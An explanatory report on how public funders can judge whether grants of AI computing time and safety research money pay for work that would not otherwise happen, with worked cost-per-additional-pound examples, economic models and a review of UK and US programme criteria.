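# Verifying that public grants for AI compute and safety research fund work that would not otherwise happen

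## What does it mean to say a project would not have gone ahead without public money?

Governments support AI research partly by giving away computing time, cloud credits and money. The recipients include universities, small firms and sometimes companies that could have paid for the work themselves. An award to someone who would have done the same work anyway changes little except who pays for it. Many public programmes therefore ask applicants what difference the award would make, which economists call additionality. The answers are hard to rely on because applicants stand to gain from the award and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

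Suppose a thirty-person company has devised a way to detect sabotage by AI coding agents and wants to test it on large models. It applies for 10,000 GPU hours on a public supercomputer (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor), and its director writes on the form that the company could not run the test otherwise. The scale is realistic. UKRI, the UK's national research funder, has offered 10,000 GPU hours per application, for use within three months, but no money. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), small and medium-sized firms could request up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project, and assessors scored each application partly on what difference public support would make.

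The director's sentence is a claim about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. Additionality is the part of the funded activity that would not have happened without the grant. Deadweight is the part of the grant that pays for activity that would have happened anyway. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending proposals, applies both terms to outcomes rather than to spending. This usually makes no difference, but a grant can change who benefits from the work without adding any spending.

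Deciding whether a project would have gone ahead without public money also requires a forecast. A company with no spare computing time today may be able to buy some in the spring, after a funding round or a fall in prices. For this reason, the UK government's *Subsidy Control Statutory Guidance* directs authorities to compare a subsidy with the likely future without it, over the short and long term, and not just with the present. An applicant that projects today's shortage into the future will overstate what the grant adds, perhaps without meaning to.

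### What "verify" can mean

Once the authority has awarded or refused the hours, nobody can observe what the company would have done that year under the other decision. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and the standard reference is Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*. A textbook section, *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, gives a medical example. A patient, Joyce, has the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but her doctors cannot learn this however closely they observe her, because she did not have it.

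When an authority rejects an applicant, it can watch what the company does next. If the company runs the project anyway, at the same scale and with its own money, it was wrong to claim that it needed the grant. The authority cannot check successful applicants' claims this way, because they have received the money. The applicant's own records may not settle the question either, since the board never had to decide whether to go ahead without a grant, and the director may not know what it would have decided. The UK government acknowledges that recipients, too, can find it hard to assess future developments, and separately warns that some have an incentive to supply information that makes a subsidy look better than it is.

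An authority can verify that a project would not have gone ahead without public money only in a weaker sense than an auditor verifies an invoice. It can gather evidence that makes the claim about one project more or less credible, such as budgets, earlier plans and what similar firms are doing. Or it can measure an average over many projects. Suppose an authority receives 200 applications, funds 100, and finds that 60 of the 100 refused applicants carry out their projects anyway. Then roughly 40 of the funded projects would not have happened without the grant, though nobody can tell which 40. This estimate assumes that the funded and refused applicants are alike. If assessors picked the stronger applicants, who could more easily have raised money elsewhere, the true number is below 40.

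In a summary of changes to its evaluation manual, the *Magenta Book*, the UK government (2026) writes that evaluation "determines attribution and additionality". That is a fair description for a programme with a good comparison group, but it overstates what evaluation can show about a single award. The government is more careful in its statutory guidance, where it accepts that an authority will sometimes be unable to tell in advance whether a scheme will change every recipient's behaviour, and expects the authority to aim for a change in a high proportion of recipients.

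### Projects that would have gone ahead in part

The director's claim was all or nothing, and reality seldom is. In the UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment guide* (2024), which public bodies use to document their reasons for a subsidy, there are four ways in which a subsidy may change what the recipient does:

- a project goes ahead that otherwise would not have, or would not have in a way that benefited a certain group or area;
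- the quality of the results measurably improves;
- the project grows in scale or scope;
- the project happens significantly earlier.

For the thirty-person company, the answer may well be one of the last three. Without the public machine, it would test its method on a small model and leave open whether the method works on a large one, or run each experiment once instead of five times and have less confidence in the result, or wait until spring. The company could then truthfully write "We could not do this otherwise" about the exact project on the form, even though it would have done most of the work anyway. The more specifically a project is described, the more of the grant appears additional, which gives applicants a reason to describe it very specifically. The UK government guards against this to some extent by ruling out subsidies for work that the recipient would have done anyway in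 a similar form, manner and timeframe, though what counts as "similar" is open to argument.

Location is harder to score. If the company would otherwise have run the test in another country, a national authority can reasonably count the whole project as additional, because the jobs and expertise come to its own territory. For the world as a whole, only the test's location has changed. Which count is right depends on what the authority wanted. Moving the work helps a programme meant to build up a domestic industry, but does very little for one meant to obtain a safety result that every developer can read.

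A laboratory may intend to fund a whole project itself and keep the results private. A grant that requires it to publish adds no research, so it is pure deadweight when measured by spending, but it may be the only reason anyone outside the laboratory learns the results.

### What an additional pound costs

Suppose a laboratory would have spent £7m of its own money on safety tests, but receives a £10m grant for them and spends only the grant. Of that £10m, £3m is additional and £7m is deadweight, so each additional pound has cost the public £10m ÷ £3m, or about £3.33. More generally, if a share *a* of the grant is additional, each additional pound costs the public 1/*a* pounds.

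The sum rests on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that the laboratory takes its own £7m out of the tests once the grant arrives. It can do this because of fungibility, the ease with which a recipient can move its own money or computing time elsewhere once a grant covers a cost. If it leaves some or all of its money in, the result changes:

| Own money left in the tests | Total spent on the tests | Additional spending | Public cost of each additional pound |
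|---|---|---|---|
| £7m | £17m | £10m | £1.00 |
| £4m | £14m | £7m | £1.43 |
| nothing | £10m | £3m | £3.33 |

In all three cases, an auditor checking receipts would find that the £10m of public money went on safety tests. The auditor would also need to know how the laboratory spent its own money, which those receipts don't show. A company can redirect computing time just as easily, by running its safety tests on a public machine and using its own freed-up processors to train its next product.

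Often the authority will have only a probability, not a firm figure, for what the laboratory would have spent without the grant. If the laboratory would have funded either the whole £10m programme or none of it, and the authority puts the chance that it would have funded the whole programme at 70%, the expected additional spending is again £3m and the expected price of each additional pound is again £3.33. The grant will be either wholly additional or wholly deadweight, and the authority will not find out which.

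Because the price of an additional pound is 1/*a*, errors in estimating additionality matter most when it is low. If an authority believes 90% of its grants are additional and the truth is 80%, it pays £1.25 for each additional pound instead of the £1.11 it expected. If it believes 20% and the truth is 10%, it pays £10 instead of £5. The price across several grants has to be calculated from their totals. Two £10m grants, one 90% additional and the other 10%, together buy £10m of extra work for £20m, or £2 per additional pound. Averaging their separate prices would wrongly give £5.56.

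All these are costs to taxpayers, which is a narrower measure than the cost to society. The £7m of deadweight has moved from taxpayers to the laboratory, and HM Treasury treats subsidies as transfers, not as the consumption of goods or services. Whether the transfer is harmless depends on what the laboratory does with the money it has saved. The loss is easier to see with computing time on a fully booked machine, because another applicant did not get the hours.

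Now change the case. The laboratory would have paid for the entire £10m programme itself, but a year later, so that the grant buys only time. To put a price on time, appraisers discount: they count a benefit that arrives next year as worth slightly less than the same benefit today. The UK's headline rate for this fell from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn of 2026, as the University of York (2026) reported. If the work is worth what it costs, then at 3% the delayed programme is worth £10m ÷ 1.03, or £9.71m, in today's terms. Bringing it forward has gained £0.29m, and each additional pound has cost about £34. (At the old rate it would have cost about £30.)

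That verdict may be too harsh for AI safety research, because plain discounting assumes that the results will be as useful next year as they are now. Test results for a model that developers are about to replace will be less useful by then. Suppose they lose 30% of their usefulness in a year. The delayed programme is then worth £10m × 0.7 ÷ 1.03, or £6.80m, the gain from speed is £3.20m, and an additional pound costs £3.12, slightly less than in the first example. The value of speed depends almost entirely on how quickly the results lose their usefulness, so an applicant who argues that a grant would speed up the work should address this. The UK government sets a similar condition, that an authority must be satisfied that bringing a project forward has justifiable public benefits of its own.

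### Why a good project may still not need a grant

The usual reason for spending public money on additional research is that it benefits people who did not pay for it. HM Treasury lists such externalities among the market failures that can justify government action. It also lists public goods, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish. A published method for detecting sabotage is close to a public good, because any developer can adopt it and the company that devised it can charge few of them.

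Suppose the company's test costs £1m, brings the company itself £0.6m in better products, and is worth £3m to everyone else. The company will decline to run it, although society as a whole would come out £2.6m ahead. A grant of a little over £0.4m, enough to fill the funding gap between what the project is worth to its owner and what the owner needs in order to proceed, changes the decision. Now raise the company's own gain to £1.2m. The benefit to others is still £3m, and every word in the application about the public interest is still true, but the company would go ahead unaided and the grant is deadweight. Large spillovers show that a project is worth having. They do not show that it needs a subsidy. (If the company would have kept the results secret, a grant that requires publication still buys others their £3m of benefit.)

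The second standard reason is financial constraints, which Aquaro, Crivellaro and colleagues (2023) present alongside the first in *Guidebook for conducting counterfactual impact evaluations of State aid schemes*. A small firm may fail to find a lender for a profitable project because lenders cannot judge it. This reason bears more directly on whether a project would have gone ahead without public money, but only for firms that really are short of finance. The UK government's case for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers for researchers and smaller firms, is more general. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that the aim is to address an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI research. That is a reason to build the machines, but it does not show which applicants would otherwise go without.

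Application forms often combine three separate questions: whether the project is good, whether the applicant needs the money, and whether the work would happen anyway. In the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*, which closed in December 2025, one criterion was that a project be highly ambitious "and/or" offer a significant opportunity that would be impossible without the public machines. A sufficiently ambitious project could therefore meet the criterion even if it would have gone ahead without them. A separate criterion asked applicants to show that the progress of their research depended on getting more computing power. An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, used the same "and/or" wording and required some evidence that computing power, not expertise, was holding applicants back. Both calls tested the need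 for computing power, but an applicant could pass either test while having the means to buy that computing power itself. The cloud access call was clearer because it scored additionality separately from national benefit, impact and deliverability.

An applicant's need for money does not determine whether a grant is additional. A rich company may not need £1m but still skip a safety test because the test earns it nothing, and a grant could change that decision. A poor company may badly need the money but have another funder about to approve the project, which could then go ahead without the grant. An applicant's wealth is still evidence of whether the project would go ahead without the grant, though it does not settle the question. The UK government observes that a £1m grant may strongly influence the decisions of a small or medium-sized firm and is likely to matter less to a multinational.

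Even if the company would not do the work without the grant, someone else might. UK subsidy law focuses first on the recipient's behaviour, and the director's sentence was likewise about one company, but the public benefits from a published safety result whoever produces it. If a rival laboratory plans to run the same test in the summer, the director may be right about the company, and the grant may still provide little more than a result a few months earlier and an independent replication. Replication has some value because it helps make research reliable, but it is not what the company said the grant would fund.

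## Would AI companies and laboratories have spent the money anyway?

Before reading an application, an authority can use the type of applicant and the type of work to judge how likely it is that the work depends on the grant. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) will almost certainly run the tests that its customers or regulators demand, even without a grant. A university group that needs more computing power than it owns probably can't do the work unless it gets one. In cases between these two, who benefits from the work matters more than how wealthy the applicant is.

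### How large the companies' own budgets are

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740bn of capital investments in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95bn on computing in the first half of the year. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least $5.93bn of this went on training, research and internal use. Public awards are far smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund totals £27m, and its first 60 projects have been chosen, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

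| Spending or award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740bn |
| Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn |
| Alignment Project, whole pool | £27m |
| Alignment Project, average grant if the first 60 projects used the whole pool | £450,000 |
| Largest award in the UK's cloud access call | £400,000 |
| 10,000 GPU hours, at an assumed $4 an hour | $40,000 |

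Anthropic spends the equivalent of £400,000 on computing about every 15 minutes, at its average rate for those six months. It can afford this, since at the end of June it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

Frontier developers also spend heavily on safety already. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that about 6% of the company's research computing goes to safety. Six per cent of $5.93bn is roughly $360m in half a year, or about ten times the Alignment Project's total pool. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 6% comes from best-effort labels for a single week and the $5.93bn includes internal use that may not be research.

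The cloud companies have less spare cash than their size suggests. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2bn in the third quarter of 2026. A manager at one of these companies could truthfully write that this year's budget is fully committed. But Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85bn from investors and Meta $95bn, so either could fund a project it wanted. Supply can also limit spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5bn in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and a grant would not have sped up those deliveries.

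### Whether tax breaks brought the data centres

Many US states exempt data centres from sales tax, which offers some evidence on whether public money changes investment on this scale. Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. The share that would not have happened anywhere in the US could be much lower, because a company that rejects one state can build in another. If 90% of the investment Virginia would have lost had gone to other states, only 9% (90% × 10%) of the companies' investment in Virginia would have been additional for the country as a whole.

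A financial model of a 100-megawatt US data centre suggests that the national effect is small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost the owner more than $500m, or over 5% of the project's value. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much, or roughly 3% of the value. A 3% difference could easily decide which of two similar sites a company chooses, but it would seldom make the company abandon a data centre for which it already has customers.

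Neither source has data on what companies would have done without the tax breaks. JLARC's estimate also predates the AI boom, and companies that now choose sites by how soon they can get electricity may respond less to tax. As with the company that would have run its test abroad, a relocated data centre counts as additional if the authority wants computing capacity on its own territory, but not if it wants more capacity worldwide.

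### What makes a company pay for safety work

If a travel agency's chatbot invents a cancellation policy, the agency loses money and may change supplier. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition leads AI developers to pay for much of this kind of safety work themselves, because it is hard to separate from making a better product. A grant to make a commercial model invent fewer facts would therefore probably fund work the developer would have done anyway.

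Liability and reputation also encourage companies to take care, but both work poorly for the worst accidents. A company cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would just bankrupt it and one ten times as large. Reputation is partly shared across an industry, which tempts each company to rely on the caution of others. Companies can overcome this temptation. Trout gives the example of US nuclear operators, who realised after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that one company's failure could damage them all, and began policing one another with the backing of a federal regulator.

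Research into rare catastrophes has the weakest commercial case because it wins few customers, exploratory work has high initial costs, and rivals can copy the results. Trout's evidence that companies neglect this research includes reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. This evidence makes underinvestment credible but does not show how much of the missing work a grant would produce. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the article.

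### A model in which customers cut back when the developer does more

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The developer first chooses how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each firm over the price of access, and each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so the developer gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model.

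Each firm adds an amount *k* of its own safety data so as to minimise the sum of its accident costs and its data costs:

*Ab* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k*

Here *n* is the developer's safety data, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well it carries over to the firm's task. *A* is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs, *b* the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, β how quickly they fall with more data, and λ the firm's price for each unit of data. The firm keeps adding data until another unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when the total, *k* + *n*^ρ, reaches

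*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the developer's work already exceeds this target, the firm adds nothing. If it falls short, the firm adds exactly the difference.

Suppose the target is 100 and the developer's work supplies 40, so each firm adds 60. If a subsidy leads the developer to supply 55, each firm cuts its contribution to 45 and the total stays at 100. An auditor would correctly find that the subsidy led the developer to do more safety work, but the products would be no safer. The subsidy would still save the firms some duplicated effort. A subsidy to the developer raises the total only when the firms are adding nothing themselves. Otherwise, the authority would have to subsidise the firms to make the products safer. If β is 1, halving the firms' price for data raises the target by about 41%.

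Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it captures only part of the gain when it bargains over access. The subsidy in the model makes each extra unit of safety data cheaper. An unconditional fixed sum would not change the developer's best choice unless the developer would otherwise have left the market. The model is theoretical and assumes identical firms and a single developer. It also excludes catastrophic risks, where the case for public money is strongest and customers are less likely to do the work themselves.

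### A model in which safety competes for scarce computing power

Gan's model includes catastrophe. A laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (making models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator wants more for safety and must take it from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when that research is finished and its chips can serve customers.

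The better source of computing power for safety work depends on how much of the computing power customers could use once the research is finished. In the main scenario, the regulator should take it only from customers if they could use more than 63.5%, and otherwise from capability research as well. Raising safety's share to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51% with the same loss of service. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

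Gan does not model a public grant, but the assumptions bear on what one could achieve. At safety's starting share of 5%, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share to 10% therefore adds only about a fifth to the rate of learning, so even a grant that doubled the hours spent on safety would produce much less than twice the knowledge. But earlier knowledge protects against more of the later danger, which helps an applicant who can claim only that a grant would speed up the work.

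The laboratory in Gan's model has no aims of its own and follows the regulator's allocation. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether a real laboratory that received public computing time would move its own computing time from safety to capability research.

### Tests that a company already has to run

Some of the work a frontier developer might propose is already required by law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce serious risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take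 effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

In California, a test that a large developer promises in its published framework is no longer really voluntary. A grant for that test adds nothing unless it pays for something beyond the promise. If the framework commits the developer to 200 test runs and the application proposes 300, at most 100 are additional. These laws largely let developers choose their tests, so an authority would have to read the framework to find out what the developer is required to do. Research into new testing methods mostly falls outside that requirement.

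Looser promises are weaker evidence of what a company will do. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it later disbanded the team responsible. Gan describes a White House accord of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors check their controls. The accord makes some monitoring likely without a grant, but it doesn't set an amount of computing power for safety research.

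Companies may neglect their legal duties, so a grant for a compulsory test could fund a test that they would otherwise skip. An authority should still not count the test as additional, because it would then be paying companies to obey the law, and the applicants least likely to obey it would appear to have the strongest case.

The thirty-person company from the earlier example has no such duties, but its customers may. A developer that must test its coding agents for sabotage could hire the company to run the tests. The law can therefore weaken the case for a grant even to a firm it does not cover.

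### Applicants who are rich but would refuse, and applicants who cannot buy

Even a rich company may be telling the truth when it says it would not do the work without a grant. Anthropic earned $16.29bn in the first half of 2026 from $2.38bn of computing for paying customers, or nearly $7 for each dollar. It reported more demand than it could serve, so moving an hour of computing from customers to safety research could cost it several times the hour's price in lost sales, though $7 is an average and the next hour might earn less. If the results would mainly help rivals, the company has good commercial reasons not to fund the work itself.

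A cash grant might not change that decision. If it paid the market price of the computing time, it would not cover the lost sales, and Anthropic cannot always buy more computing time. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants. Time on a public supercomputer could change the decision, provided that the company did not then cut its own safety computing.

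Small buyers face a harder market. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Established suppliers want multi-year contracts and larger down payments, and some start-ups have turned to unreliable suppliers. Large suppliers often prefer long contracts with the biggest laboratories, according to a Politico report carried by Antena 3. A start-up that needs 10,000 hours for one experiment is an unattractive customer even if it can pay.

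Investors and founders quoted in Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) say that Indian start-ups with money and free cloud credits wait three or four months for chips. Those quoted have an interest in drawing attention to the shortage, and much of their evidence is about buying chips, which can take longer than renting them. If they are right, a funder cannot reliably tell from an applicant's bank balance whether it could run an experiment this month.

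It may be a better guide to whether the experiment would happen eventually. Suppose a grant brings a £400,000 project forward by four months. If, as assumed earlier, results lose 30% of their usefulness in a year and the discount rate is 3%, waiting would reduce the project's value by about 12%, or £48,000. The public would therefore spend about £8 for each additional £1 of value. The grant would be worth far more if the delay would have led the start-up to drop the project or left its engineers with nothing useful to do.

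### When another funder would have paid

Universities and non-profit safety groups can rarely afford a large project without a grant, so the main doubt about their claims is whether someone else would have paid. AI companies are among the possible funders. OpenAI gave £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. In the United States, National Compute, a company that pools computing capacity from many suppliers, plans to donate $100m of computing credits to the government's Genesis Mission for AI in science, Antena 3 reported.

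If *q* is the probability that another funder would have paid for the same project, the authority should multiply the additional part of its grant by 1 − *q*. For example, if *q* is 40%, a £400,000 grant to a group with no money of its own has an expected additional value of £240,000. The discount should be smaller if the other funder would have paid for only half the project, or paid a year later.

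That calculation treats the other funder's money as lost, but the funder can now spend it on something else. If it goes to another safety project that is 80% as valuable per pound, the grant is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 92% of its face value, to safety research as a whole, which is £368,000. If the other funder is a company that spends the freed money on its products, the safety value stays at £240,000. Displacing a charity that funds only AI safety therefore does much less harm than displacing a company's safety budget.

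Estimating *q* is the hard part. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or about 7.5%. If three other funders were equally selective and decided independently, an average applicant would have about a 21% chance of persuading at least one of them. The chance is probably higher for successful applicants, because they are better than average and funders tend to like the same proposals. AISI could get a better estimate by finding out how many of the 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund went ahead.

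Pooling money in a common fund can lower *q* for the projects the fund supports, because a single rejection may close off several sources at once. Without the fund, OpenAI, Microsoft and a public authority could each have considered the same proposal separately. And if OpenAI would have given £5.6m to similar research anyway, the fund has only redirected that money.

### Starting estimates by type of applicant

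The figures below are rough judgments based on the evidence in this section, and any of them could be wrong by 20 percentage points or more. The first column of percentages is the share of a typical grant that pays for work the applicant would not have funded itself. The second also excludes work that another funder would have paid for or a competitor would have done. Neither column counts relocated work as additional.

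| Applicant and work | Applicant would not have paid | After allowing for others | Public cost of each additional pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer: tests that customers or the law demand | 5% | 5% | £20.00 |
| Frontier developer: safety research that mainly helps others | 50% | 40% | £2.50 |
| Cloud or data-centre company: new capacity | 10% | 5% | £20.00 |
| Start-up: experiment needing scarce computing time | 40% | 30% | £3.33 |
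| University group: experiment beyond its own machines | 80% | 60% | £1.67 |
| Non-profit safety group: research project | 90% | 54% | £1.85 |

The university figure is for work that needs a lot of computing power, but the Alignment Project's first grants also went to economists who study incentives and information. Academics with permanent posts can often pursue theory without a grant, though more slowly. The non-profit figure assumes a 40% chance of another funder. The right figure might be half the table's estimate for a well-known group with several regular donors, and could be nearly the full 90% for a new group with none.

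The two rows for frontier developers differ by a factor of eight, so an authority that excluded these companies would lose some projects worth funding. An authority that admitted them without looking at the type of work could pay £20 for each additional pound of spending. The 5% estimates need the most care, because if the true figure is 2%, the cost rises to £50.

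## What do public AI programmes ask applicants to show?

Some authorities require applicants to describe in writing what their project would look like without public money, and they score the answer. Others ask only whether the project needs a lot of computing power. The Alignment Project, the £27m safety fund, did not ask what would happen without its funding, either in its first-stage form or in its published criteria. When programmes do ask, the answer often has little effect, because assessors combine it with other criteria or disregard it when too many people apply.

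### How authorities word the question

Innovate UK, which funds innovation in businesses, has asked some of the most direct questions. In its 2025 *Sovereign AI* competition, for projects costing £50,000 to £120,000, it asked each business to explain the "added value" of a grant in up to 400 words. Applicants had to say what the project would look like without public funding, which other sources of finance they had tried, and why those were unsuitable. In another answer, they had to compare the project with what they would otherwise spend their money on.

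The prompt about other finance is especially useful because an investor's refusal usually leaves an email that someone could check, but Innovate UK did not ask for it. Applicants had to attach a project plan and a risk register, and could attach appendices on their technical approach and team. The form had no place for evidence of what would happen without the grant, so the three assessors had to rely on the applicant's account. The prompt about the project without public funding was one of six under added value, which was one of ten scored answers. If every answer and every prompt carried equal weight, it was worth less than 2% of the marks.

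AISI used stricter wording for its Challenge Fund, which offered academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". In the cloud access call, the UK government asked more broadly, "what difference would AIRR support make?" This wording is better, because a company can truthfully answer that the support would make its test larger or bring it forward by four months. The Challenge Fund's wording encourages the same company to claim that the test would not happen at all without funding.

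UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) also let applicants cite a significant opportunity that would be impossible without AIRR, but did not require it. Projects had to show a high degree of "ambition, novelty and/or" such an opportunity, so ambition could be enough, as in the earlier AIRR calls.

The tests on AIRR's other routes were even easier to pass. For Rapid Access, which offered smaller companies up to 20,000 GPU hours, UKRI (2025) had a member of staff check whether AIRR "would add value to the project". Free computing time adds some value to almost any AI project. For the larger awards on its Innovator route, UKRI (2025) asked whether the resources requested were appropriate and justified. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which invests in AI companies, has its own route to AIRR for start-ups. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* lists a "material compute requirement" as one of the four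 criteria. None of these criteria excludes a company that could pay for the computing itself.

The United States has a similar programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation ended its pilot status on 1 September 2026 with a five-year, $35m agreement, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). Proposals are less than three pages long and at least two reviewers read each one, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot. A committee that includes every supplier of computing then matches the chosen proposals to machines. One of the six criteria in the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 call was the need for the advanced computing on offer, but none concerned what the applicant would do without it.

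NAIRR relies more on restricting who may apply. According to Granted, researchers, educators, non-profits and federal agencies are eligible, but start-ups and small businesses are eligible only if they have federal funding. This excludes most companies that could pay for their own computing, but it also admits start-ups whose federal grants may already cover some of it.

| Programme | What applicants must show | Evidence | Weight | If demand exceeds supply |
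|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR cloud call | What difference AIRR support would make | Written answer | One of four scored categories | Filter on two other categories, then a ballot |
| AIRR open access call | Ambition, novelty and/or an opportunity impossible without AIRR | Written application | Part of a single star rating | Tiers, with a lottery inside a tier |
| AIRR Innovator route | That the hours requested are appropriate and justified | Written application | One of five questions | Tiers, with a lottery inside a tier |
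| Innovate UK competition | The project without public funding, and other finance tried | Up to 400 words, no appendix | Part of one of ten scored answers | Highest scores, adjusted for variety |
| Alignment Project, first stage | Nothing about the counterfactual | None | None | Reviewers shortlist on five other criteria |
| NAIRR, 2024 call | Need for advanced computing | Short proposal | One of six criteria | Reviewers select, then a committee matches projects to machines |

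### The cloud call's ballot

Companies had one week in July 2026 to apply to the cloud call. Assessors were told to ignore linked documents and to give unclear answers the lowest mark the evidence justified. The UK government planned to choose about 20 projects by total score while keeping a spread of sectors and company sizes.

If far too many companies applied, assessors would filter the applications on national benefit and deliverability alone, and a ballot would pick the 20 winners from those that passed. If 100 of 300 applicants passed, a company that had already approved its own cloud budget would have the same one-in-five chance in the ballot as a company with no budget, however each had answered the additionality question. The answers also matter little if fewer than 20 good applications arrive, because there is enough computing for all of them, so the answers can decide awards only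 when demand is somewhat above supply.

The filter may even favour projects that would go ahead anyway. To do well on deliverability, a company needs a mature project and a capable team, and investors look for the same things. By the rough estimate given earlier, start-ups would not have paid for about 40% of such work themselves. At that rate, £3.2m of the £8m spent on 20 awards of £400,000 would fund work that the companies would not have funded. If choosing by additionality raised the share to 60%, that amount would rise to £4.8m.

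That gain depends on honest answers, and companies would have more reason to exaggerate if the answer decided who entered the ballot. Leaving additionality out of the filter is defensible if assessors cannot check what applicants tell them. (A ballot also leaves comparable groups of winners and losers, which is useful to anyone who later wants to measure the programme's effect.)

### Applicants who review each other

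In the open access call, UKRI offered up to 8m GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Applicants could request between 50,000 and 1.4m hours, so the total was enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Each applicant agreed to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline lost their place in the competition. Applicants reviewed proposals from a different pool than their own, so marking down a proposal could not improve the reviewer's ranking.

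Reviewers of this kind can judge how much computing an experiment needs and roughly what it would cost to rent, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the applicant would have rented it without the grant. UKRI collected project costs and subsidy histories from businesses, but reviewers did not score that part of the form.

Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), reviewers gave each application a single rating of one to five stars, with no separate mark for the counterfactual. An application could earn three stars, defined as good, by meeting "most" of the criteria to an acceptable level, so it could fail on the counterfactual and still be rated good.

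UKRI also wanted evidence that a team had used graphics processors before and that its progress depended on getting more. The first requirement may have worked against some of the applicants with the strongest claims. Past use suggests that a team can run the experiment, but also shows that it has found processors somewhere. A group that has never had access cannot supply evidence of past use, though it could start with one of AIRR's smaller awards for first-time users.

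Under the rules, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers and serves the top tier first. If a tier requests more hours than remain, UKRI uses partial randomisation, a lottery among applications that have passed a quality threshold. For example, if 8m hours are available and the top tier requests 6m and the middle tier 10m, everyone in the top tier gets an award and UKRI allocates the remaining 2m hours by lottery, covering a fifth of the middle tier's request. (In practice each pool of reviewers has its own share of the hours, so the odds differ.) The counterfactual criterion can therefore still affect awards when demand is high, because it can move an application between tiers, though how much it matters depends on the individual reviewer.

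### What companies have to pay themselves

Businesses in the open access call also had to pay part of the project's cost. UKRI limited the share of eligible costs that public support could cover, and set this limit, called the support ratio, by company size and type of research. The types included industrial research, which is work to gain new knowledge that could lead to new or much better products, and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to build or improve them. If an award covers a share *r* of the eligible costs, the company must spend (1 − *r*)/*r* pounds of its own for each pound of computing it receives.

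| Company size | Ratio, industrial research | Own spending per £100,000 of computing | Ratio, experimental development | Own spending per £100,000 of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | £43,000 | 45% | £122,000 |
| Medium | 60% | £67,000 | 35% | £186,000 |
| Large | 50% | £100,000 | 25% | £300,000 |

The ratios for large companies come from the earlier Innovator route because UKRI gave none in the open access call. Feasibility studies have the same ratios as industrial research.

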